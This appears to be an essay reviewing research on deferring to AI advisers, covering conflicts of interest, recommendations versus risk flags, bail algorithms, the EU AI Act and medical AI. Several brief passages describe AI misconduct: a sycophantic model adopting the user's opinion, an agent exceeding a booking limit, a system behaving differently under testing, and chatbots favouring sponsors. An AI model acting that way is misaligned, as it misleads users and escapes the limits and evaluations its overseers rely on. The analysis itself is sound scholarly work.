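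A model that gives in to your opinion differs from the therapist because its divergence grows with your own error, from zero when you are right, so you can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, so she should be 95% confident when they agree. If the AI is instead given her opinion first and adopts it in half of their disagreements, whether or not she is right, its accuracy falls to 80%, and their agreement justifies only 80% confidence. She can avoid this by getting the AI's answer before giving her own.

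In the experiment by Alnasser and colleagues, models often referred users to somebody else when their advice was challenged, doing so in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but in only 6% of replies about facts. Referring someone to a doctor may be the right response, but it could also leave the singer without an answer when she asks for reasons, especially if she has already seen the doctor.

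#### Aims nobody intended

An AI system may also pursue outcomes that neither its provider nor its users chose. Suppose the singer tells an AI agent to book no more than 40 therapy sessions for her, but it finds a way to book 50.

This would be a serious problem for delegation, though it wouldn't show that the agent's advice was biased, since the agent might have misunderstood her instructions. The limit of 0.95 protected the singer because the therapist couldn't choose anything higher. A limit on an AI agent protects the user only if the agent stays within it or something else stops the agent from exceeding it.

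Sobel and Crawford's expert also knows his own aims, and the singer knows what kind of thing a therapist might want. If an AI system has unintended aims, its developer and users may not know even what kind of aims they are. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot promotes a sponsor or gives in to a user. It is much harder to estimate a probability like p in the example above, where the divergence is large but appears only in unusual situations, and harder still if the system behaves differently under testing.

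### Does AI reduce conflicts of interest?

Lange suggests in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI authorities work "without social or economic pressures", which could reduce the conflicts of interest common among human experts. Cain describes a severe case in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation on such conflicts. The energy company Enron had paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees since 1986. Less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 bank analysts who followed the company still rated its shares a "Buy" or "Strong Buy".

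Lange is right that an AI system has no salary to protect and no client to please. But its provider has investors, advertisers and competitors, and can design the system so that they influence its advice. Lange's point therefore applies best to a narrow system that reads scans for a hospital and earns its maker nothing extra when it finds a tumour, and much less well to a chatbot whose provider earns money when users buy things or keep talking.

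A conflict of interest can also affect more people when the adviser is a chatbot. If one surgeon takes a commission, her own patients suffer, and they may get better advice from a second surgeon. But when a provider changes a popular chatbot, everyone who uses it can get the same biased advice on the same day.

One advantage of AI advisers is that their conflicts of interest are easier to study. Researchers can give the same model the same request thousands of times, with and without a sponsor, and compare the answers, which they can't do with a surgeon. But this helps users only if independent researchers can test the version people use, along with its hidden instructions.

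### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it so that, in theory, people can discount the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment with 147 students, published in 2005. Some of the students, called "estimators", estimated the value of six jars of coins, seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. They also got a suggestion from an "adviser", who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30.

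The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator's answer was and others according to how high it was. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What advisers earned money for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

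The advisers' conflict of interest raised their average suggestion by $3.68 when the conflict was secret and by $7.68 when it was disclosed, so estimators needed to discount the advice about twice as much after disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they didn't discount it enough. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while their advisers earned more. A later experiment with house prices had much the same result.

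Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate more because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A follow-up study found strong evidence for this second explanation. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was weaker, because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

A warning can also fail because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate the population of the United States and other such figures, and suggested answers that were 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

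Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest may even lead people to follow bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice rolls with different prizes. One roll was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers got a reward if the person chose the other. When these advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people took it, compared with 81% when the advisers also had to disclose their reward. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but it also made them more uncomfortable refusing it, because refusing would suggest that the adviser was corrupt or that they didn't want to help the adviser.

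Disclosure laws have had mixed results outside the laboratory. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of rules that make drug companies reveal their payments to doctors. In Massachusetts, prescriptions for several kinds of drug fell after a disclosure law. The federal law of 2012 had little effect on average payments, and companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

How far these results apply to AI depends on why disclosure failed. Users are less likely to worry about offending a chatbot, and people in the dice experiments were less likely to follow bad advice when they chose in private. A chatbot may not feel guilt, but its designers may find it easier to favour a sponsor once the sponsorship is labelled. Users should still find a suggestion hard to ignore, since that difficulty doesn't depend on who made it. In *Commercial Persuasion*, models occasionally presented the sponsorship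 itself as a sign of a book's quality or relevance. Some patients seem to make a similar mistake unprompted, taking a drug company's payments to their doctor as evidence of the doctor's standing.

Disclosure worked better when people also heard from an adviser with no conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues found that this required almost perfect conditions. People had to get both pieces of advice at the same time, know which adviser had the conflict, and see advice that was clearly biased. The singer can get a second answer from another AI system within seconds, but it is harder for her to know that this system has no conflict, particularly if the companies behind both systems sell advertising.

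## Do people treat an AI's information and its recommendations differently?

When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people must correct for the bias in its recommendation themselves, and they tend to correct too little. Another safeguard is to give people the AI's information without its recommendation. People may respond differently to the two, although a perfect reasoner who knew how the adviser turned its information into a recommendation would respond to both in the same way.

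Some courts in the United States have a written rule for turning predictions into recommendations, which makes them a good place to look for a difference. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula combines three risk scores for each defendant with other information, such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate from people awaiting trial, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A more tolerant county could recommend a signature bond for a defendant with the same scores as one for whom Dane County recommends cash bail.

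### Recommending the police or flagging a risk

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men having mental health emergencies. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

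One group decided without AI, and the others saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Creating the biased model took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants got a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others got a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

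Participants showed no significant bias without AI. But when the biased model gave recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men. For example, a clinician who would call the police on 40% of Caucasian men would call them on about 51% of African-American men in the same situations. The odds were 1.49 times as high for Muslim men, and non-experts showed similar disparities. When the biased model only flagged a risk, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

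The researchers also measured how much a suggestion to call the police, or the equivalent flag, multiplied the odds that participants would call. A value of 1 means the suggestion or flag had no influence.

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

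Flags reduced the influence of the unbiased model as well as the biased one, and non-experts didn't significantly follow even the unbiased flags. A hospital that switches from recommendations to flags would therefore gain some protection against a biased system but lose some of the benefit of an accurate one. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. But Adam and colleagues suggest this may be because the biased model's output favored calling the police more often overall, which clinicians could have found unreasonable whatever the man's race.

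The evidence that flags have less influence is stronger than the evidence that they remove racial bias. For clinicians using the biased model, the 95% confidence intervals for its influence do not overlap, at 1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags. The intervals for the disparity between African-American and Caucasian men overlap a lot, at 1.06 to 2.25 for recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 for flags. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may not trigger the biases that a name or an accent would.

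The difference probably comes from how people process the two messages, not from flags letting people apply their own values. The instructions had already told participants what to do about a man who might be violent, so a flag and a recommendation pointed to the same action. Someone who reads "call for police help" can simply agree, but someone who reads "risk of violence" still has to decide whether the man is dangerous and may reread the summary to do so.

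### Adding a recommendation to a score

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of recommendations from that of information, using real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges had risk scores before they had recommendations. Officials scored each defendant from 0 to 24 on a checklist that predicted whether they would miss court or get arrested again. They then phoned a judge, who could hear whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24) and decided within minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason such as "flight risk".

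The recommendation also contained a policy choice. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32%. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4. It chose scores below 14, so it was asking judges to release many more people based on the same predictions.

After the law, the share of lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The recommendation may not explain all of the increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time.

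To deal with this, Albright compares defendants just on either side of two boundaries. The gaps below are the differences between the two sides in how often defendants got lenient bail.

| Boundary | What changed at the boundary after the law | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14) | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6) | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

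At the upper boundary, the gap in lenient bail rates between defendants just below and just above it grew by 6.2 percentage points after the law introduced the recommendation. Defendants just above the boundary got lenient bail 16% of the time, so the increase equals about 40% of their rate. They were also more likely to have felony convictions, but that was true before the law too, so subtracting the earlier gap removes the effect of this difference.

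Judges got the same recommendation on both sides of the lower boundary, so any gap in their decisions there comes from the risk level alone. Before the law, this gap was already 80% of its later size, which suggests that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions for these marginal cases.

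Albright thinks the recommendation worked by making mistakes less damaging to the judge. Suppose a judge expects criticism with a severity of 1 if she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail because of it, and a severity of 10 if she releases someone who then commits a crime. She will release people whose risk is below 10%. If she can say she followed the state's recommendation, the criticism for releasing someone who commits a crime might fall to 5, and she will release people up to a risk of 20%. The recommendation has changed her incentives without changing her beliefs about the defendants.

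Some anecdotal evidence supports this. During a period of bail reform, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) also reports strategic uses of risk scores, based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts.

But the court data can't show what judges were worried about. They may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The recommendation might also have told them something about the risk. A judge who knew that a defendant was at "moderate" risk didn't know what probability this meant, and could have taken the recommendation as a sign that it was lower than she had assumed. That explanation works less well for people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the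 checklist's risk factors, since any judge could see that they were low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The study has less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier gaps are less certain. It also concerns a simple checklist backed by a state legislature. A chatbot's recommendation probably gives a judge much less protection from blame, although it might protect an employee whose company told her to use the chatbot.

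Two other American studies that Albright discusses also suggest that recommendations affect decisions. When the immigration authorities stopped their risk tool from recommending release, release rates fell by half, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time. When officials miscalculated recommended sentences, the errors affected the sentences people received.

### Do people resist being told what to do?

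Harris and Lawson (2021), in *What we ought to do is…*, expected people to be warier of recommendations than of facts. They ran two experiments with about 570 online workers in total, who read 16 short items about human experts. Some saw each expert state a fact, while others saw the expert recommend an action. All participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported the proposal, how much it had changed what they knew, and how much they trusted the expert or the information.

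Overall, neither experiment found a significant difference between facts and prescriptions. In the first, participants gave facts higher ratings for support and for changing what they knew, but trusted both kinds of expert equally. In the second, facts got more support and trust than prescriptions about what "we" should do as a society, but not more than prescriptions about what "you" should do. People may therefore resist mainly experts who make policy, which fits Bennett's Covid-19 examples better than the singer's decision about her own throat.

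The items also changed more than the form of the advice. In one, a doctor says that treatment with MDMA reduces depression and anxiety by 40%. In the prescriptive version, she gives this figure as a reason to decriminalise the drug. Both groups then rated their support for using it in treatment, but someone could easily support that use and still be put off by a doctor who wants to decriminalise the drug.

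These results are compatible with those of Adam and colleagues and Albright, because people's opinions of an adviser can differ from how they use its advice. In the earlier dice experiment, disclosure lowered trust but raised compliance. Adam and colleagues also cite research in which experts thought an AI's advice was of lower quality, but made about as many errors as non-experts when the advice was wrong. For high-stakes decisions, people's choices seem a better guide than their stated opinions.

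### A risk score can change priorities too

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) found that a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk, as well as how much risk they think there is. So even a plain score can affect the value judgments it seems to leave to the person deciding.

Suppose a judge detains people when she thinks their risk of reoffending is above 40%. She estimates one man's risk at 35%, so she plans to release him. An algorithm's risk score is also 35%, but seeing the number makes her give more weight to risk and less to his liberty. If she lowers her threshold to 30%, he stays in jail, even though she has learned nothing new about him.

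This can also increase inequality between groups. Suppose the average risk score is 30% in one group and 40% in another, and each extra point of risk raises the chance of detention by one point, so the groups' detention rates differ by 10 points. If seeing the scores makes people respond one and a half times as strongly to risk, the difference grows to 15 points, even if every score is accurate. Green and Chen found that the shift in their experiment led to harsher decisions about Black defendants compared with white ones. Government Technology reports that participants didn't seem to notice that their thinking had changed, so a court that adopts a scoring system could change its detention policy without anyone deciding to.

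A recommendation can be more open to public debate than a score. Kentucky's legislature wrote its preference for leniency into a law, where voters and judges could see it and object. When a score makes judges stricter, there is no such rule to debate. In *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale draw a related distinction for drug insurance, where advice may change what people believe about a plan's features or how they value those features.

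It is hard to know how large this effect would be among judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) warns that experiments on risk scores usually recruit online workers, who aren't representative of experts and don't make real decisions. An experienced judge might have a more settled view of how much risk is acceptable. She also has a reputation to protect, which could make a high score harder to ignore.

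### What happens when people overrule the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Letting people overrule the machine can protect against this, but only if they do so at the right times.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined this question among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw an algorithm's risk assessment with a recommendation to release or detain, and they often overrode the recommendation. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more of them miss court or get arrested again, which may reflect her values and not her skill. So the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants.

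The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it from the records of other judges. This was possible because defendants came before judges more or less at random. The result depends on the estimates being right, though several other ways of making them gave similar answers.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Raz warns about this loss in his track-record argument.

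The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

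These judges would have done better, on average, by deferring more. But the study holds fixed how many people each judge releases, so it doesn't show that they should defer on everything. The algorithm can be better at ranking defendants by risk and still be no help in deciding how many of them should be in jail.

#### Combining people and AI

The same problem shows up across many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's input.

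A person and an AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review shows this with two tasks that used the same design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

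If people's errors were independent of the AI's, we can estimate that when exactly one of them was right, people chose the right answer about 60% of the time for hotel reviews. They would have got 69% by always siding with the AI. For birds, they chose correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always sided with themselves. People who know a subject well also seem better at knowing when to trust themselves, so someone who consults an AI because she doesn't know the subject may be worse at judging when to follow it.

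Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments also tested the AI by itself.

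The gap behind the better performer looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't good evidence that people are getting worse at using AI. The newer review relied on AI agents to find and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples. It also covers published, peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the systems people now use. Still, it offers no evidence that generative AI has solved the problem of when to overrule an adviser.

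### Better ways to present advice

#### Leaving out the recommendation

The crisis hotline experiment supports using descriptive output, such as a flag or a probability. Descriptive output also leaves the value judgements to a person, which is a moral argument for using it, although *Owning Decisions* warns that descriptive systems can still favour some goals and values over others.

Workers may also treat a flag more like a recommendation than participants did in the experiment, because participants faced no blame for ignoring one. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after a system had labelled them high risk. An emergency worker may follow a flag to protect herself, because it will be in the records if she ignores it and a man then attacks someone.

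Withholding a recommendation could also make people think less of the adviser. *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life* (Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig, 2020) found that people judge experts less favourably when the experts leave the decision to them. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that stops its chatbot from giving recommendations could lose users to a company whose chatbot tells them what to do.

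Alternatively, the system could still give a recommendation but show how it reached it. A bail system could give its estimate of a defendant's risk, say 12%, and show that it recommends release because the county accepts risks up to 20%. A judge could then accept the 12% estimate but reject the 20% threshold. She might still defer to both, but she would at least know that they are separate judgments.

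#### Giving reasons for and against each option

A system could instead list the evidence for and against each option and leave the person to weigh it. The singer would then see the risk to her voice, which a bare recommendation to operate might leave out. But the system would still choose what to list, so it could favour one option without making false claims, as the models that promoted sponsored books mostly did.

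The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but they report this only for the comparison with people working alone. Explanations might simply make people follow the AI more often, which would improve results when the AI is better than they are and worsen them when it isn't.

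*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which an explanation could increase trust even when its content was random, and recommends discouraging people from asking models for the reasons behind their outputs. That seems too strong for advice, because the singer can check a claim about recovery times whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. The danger is that she treats a list of reasons as proof that the model's recommendation is sound, without checking any of them.

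#### Deciding before seeing the advice

People could also record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that their opinion stays independent and agreement with the AI still counts as evidence.

People who write down their own answer first may become attached to it. That would be harmful for those who perform worse than the AI and already overrule it too often, as most of the bail judges did. Writing down an answer also takes time, which people may not have in an emergency.

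A hospital or court that keeps both answers can also work out later which of its staff improve on the AI, and on what kinds of case. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits everyone, because the right policy depends on how well each person predicts. Without a record of first answers, it is hard to tell someone who has useful private information from someone who is merely confident.

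#### Dividing the work

In most of the experiments, the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer, and then the person chose between them. They could instead do different parts of the task. Only 3 experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a correlation across very different studies, so the division may not be the cause.

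The work could be divided according to the parts of a recommendation. The AI would estimate the chance of a cure, the singer would decide how bad losing her voice would be, and a simple calculation would combine the two. She wouldn't need to judge whether the AI's estimate was right in her case, which the hotel results suggest she might do badly. But she might find it hard to put a number on losing her voice, and an AI that helped her choose one could influence the decision.

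### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law treats information and recommendations together. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions as a particular concern with systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls, so a real version of the crisis hotline system would have to comply.

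The duty was to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Covering both kinds of output makes sense because Green and Chen found that a score alone can change people's priorities. But making users aware of their bias may not protect them much. Green and Chen's participants didn't seem to notice the change in their priorities, and a warning made no significant difference in the experiments on misleading numbers described earlier. Showing flags by default, or asking for the user's own answer first, doesn't depend on the user noticing her own bias.

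It is easier to give people the power to override a recommendation than the skill to do it well. Kentucky's judges could override one with a couple of words on the phone. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overrode recommendations, and mostly made their decisions worse. Article 14 would give people like them the ability to disagree with an AI, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether their disagreements improve the results.

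## How far should doctors and patients follow a medical AI?

Researchers have tested medical AI in large randomised trials, so doctors have better evidence than most people about when to overrule an AI. The evidence is strongest for reading images and weaker for choosing treatments, partly because a treatment can be right for one patient and wrong for another with the same disease.

### From the scan to the treatment

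Bennett's 43-year-old patient accepts what her doctor tells her about her breast cancer but may still refuse chemotherapy. Suppose her case began with a screening mammogram, and an AI put her chance of having cancer at 3%. The clinic must either recall her for more tests or send her home, so someone has to choose the probability at which a scan counts as "positive". If missing a cancer is k times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the clinic should recall everyone whose risk is above:

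1/(k + 1)

If k is 50, the threshold is about 2% and her scan is positive, but if k is 20, the threshold is about 4.8% and the same scan is negative. Two clinics that agree exactly about her risk could therefore give her opposite results. A doctor who hears only "positive" can't tell how much of that result comes from the image and how much from the clinic's view of k.

A screening programme can't easily ask every woman for her own k. Using one threshold for everyone seems reasonable when a positive result leads only to another appointment, but it would be harder to defend if a positive result led to an operation.

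Suppose a biopsy then finds cancer. Whether the cells are cancerous is mostly a question of fact, although pathologists had to decide which abnormal cells to call cancer, and a broader definition includes more growths that would never have harmed anyone.

Suppose the AI's prognosis is that 85 in 100 women like her will be alive and free of cancer in ten years if they have surgery and radiation, and 89 in 100 if they also have chemotherapy. Both figures may be right, but somebody chose to measure survival without cancer and to stop at ten years. The figures leave out months of discomfort and the job she has just gone back to. Chemotherapy would help about 4 of the 100 women, but all 100 would have to go through it. She should accept it only if going through it is less than a twenty-fifth as bad, for her, as the outcome it might prevent. If the AI just gives her a list with chemotherapy at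 the top, she won't know that the answer depends on this comparison.

### Whose values did Watson use?

IBM sold a system that produced lists of this kind. Watson for Oncology combined a patient's records with material from more than 300 medical journals and 200 textbooks, and sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, trained it. According to Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela in *Ethics of medical AI*, the system ranked the options by "disease-free survival". Doctors could look up the side effects separately.

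McDougall (2019) argues in *Computer knows best?* that a system like this could bring back paternalistic medicine if its value judgements are fixed and hidden. For example, a doctor writing on IBM's Watson Health blog described a patient who wanted the best treatment that wouldn't cause hair loss or nausea, because her daughter was getting married the following month. Ranking treatments by disease-free survival would not take those preferences into account.

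One reply to McDougall is that Watson only gave advice. Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish supporting a decision from making it, and say that, at least in theory, the doctor and patient still decide. Watson therefore didn't choose anyone's treatment, but this doesn't fully answer McDougall, because people may follow a recommendation without asking what it assumes. Di Nucci and colleagues share some of her worry. They point out that IBM made disease-free survival the default goal by choosing it, although doctors and patients used to argue about whether it should be the goal. They also warn against choosing a goal just because it is easy to measure.

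#### Systems that ask

McDougall thinks AI could also improve matters. A "value-flexible" system would ask the patient what she wants from treatment and respond to her answer. In the chemotherapy example, it would ask how bad chemotherapy would be for her compared with a relapse. If she said it would be more than one twenty-fifth as bad, the system would rank surgery and radiation alone first.

This would be better than a fixed ranking, but she may not know how bad chemotherapy would be. If she answers a thirtieth today and a twentieth tomorrow, the ranking reverses. The system should therefore show her how close her answer is to the point where its advice would change. Someone would also have to check that the new rankings fit what patients care about. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) considers how to measure that fit.

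A system with the right goal can still give a recommendation that the patient can't assess. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, a patient who would put up with severe discomfort to live until her granddaughter is born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her best. An AI trained to maximise life-years could recommend palliative care, for instance because it estimates that chemotherapy won't keep her alive long enough. If Bob defers because the AI's goal matches Alice's, neither of them learns why it recommended palliative care. If the AI instead gave them its estimate that she would live four months with chemotherapy, and the baby was due in six, Alice could conclude for herself that the treatment was unlikely to keep her alive until the birth.

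#### Systems that predict

Some patients can't say what treatment they want because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. Doctors usually ask the family, but relatives often guess wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed studies that compared relatives' guesses with patients' own answers, and found that relatives were right about 68% of the time. Philosophers have proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use the stated preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient would want.

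High accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify following a system that predicts which treatment a patient would choose. If 80% of women in a certain situation would choose chemotherapy, a system that predicts "yes" for all of them is right 80% of the time but wrong about every woman who would refuse. A system trained on a patient's own messages and past choices might do better, but it would need access to very private information.

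Predicting a patient's preferences makes most sense when the alternative is a relative's guess. If the patient is able to decide, her doctor can ask her. A prediction isn't consent, and showing it to her first might influence her answer.

#### Was Watson's advice any good?

Doctors also had little evidence that Watson's advice was good by its own standard, because most studies measured how often it agreed with local specialists. Di Nucci and colleagues report agreement of 96% for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer in India, but only about 40% in some South Korean studies. The Indian study counted it as agreement even when the specialists' choice was only in Watson's amber group.

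Agreement with doctors can show that a system is roughly as good as they are, which is a reason to use it if it saves them time, but it can't show that the system is better, because a better system would sometimes disagree with them. When they disagree, someone still has to find out who was right. In one study, doctors changed 13.6% of treatments after consulting Watson, and an oncologist quoted in OncLive's *IBM Seeks Niche for Watson for Oncology* said it wasn't clear the changes were for the better. In 2018, several news outlets reported that IBM's internal documents described some of Watson's advice as "unsafe and incorrect".

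### What does the law leave to the patient?

British law on informed consent distinguishes medical facts from the patient's choice. In 1999, Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland. Mothers with diabetes had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because the chance of serious injury to the baby was very small. She also thought most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

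In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that an obstetrician should have told her patient about a risk of vaginal delivery. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

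The doctor can therefore estimate the size of a risk, but can't decide by medical expertise alone whether it is important enough to mention. A 1% risk to the voice might be a minor detail for most patients but essential for a singer to know about. A doctor who passes on an AI's ranking without mentioning the side effects could make the same mistake as Montgomery's obstetrician, even if every probability behind the ranking is correct.

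In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors needn't offer a treatment they don't consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports them. This is sensible, since few patients would want a list of every conceivable treatment. But an AI that shortens the list of options before the doctor sees it could remove a reasonable one without the doctor or patient knowing.

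#### Do patients want to choose?

In six experiments with 3,867 people, Kassirer and colleagues found that people think less of experts who leave the decision to them. In the first, participants imagined choosing between two medical procedures. Every doctor explained that the procedures had different risks and that either could turn out well. Some doctors then recommended one, while others told the patient that the choice was theirs.

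Participants rated doctors who recommended a procedure as more helpful than those who didn't (4.58 versus 4.04 out of 7) and more competent, but equally ethical. In another experiment, people read about one doctor of each kind side by side, and 67.5% chose the one who made a recommendation. In a separate survey of 127 doctors, about half expected patients to prefer the doctor who didn't make one.

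These results are compatible with *Montgomery*, because the participants who got a recommendation had also heard about the risks and could still refuse. The experiments are evidence against doctors withholding their opinion, which the law doesn't require them to do. But they measured what people thought of the doctor, so they can't show whether a recommendation helps patients make better choices.

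Most of the decisions were also hypothetical. In the one experiment with real prizes, people chose between two raffles, and overall they did not prefer advisers who recommended one of them. Only people who found the choice hard preferred those advisers. Serious medical decisions are often hard, and *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* points out that patients may be ill and anxious when they make them. These are reasons to give patients a recommendation if they want one, but they also make a bad recommendation more dangerous.

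A doctor could avoid much of this danger by saying what the recommendation depends on. She might tell Bennett's patient, "I'd have the chemotherapy if a 4-point better chance of staying free of cancer is worth several months of feeling ill."

### What have the trials found?

#### Reading images

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews them alongside the earlier ones.

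| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also had 44% less reading to do. The trial's main aim was to check that this saving didn't lead to many more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20% rise in the cancers that appear between screenings. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the AI passed. But the 20% limit was also a value judgement, because it treats about 0.35 more of these cancers per 1,000 women as acceptable in exchange for saving radiologists' time.

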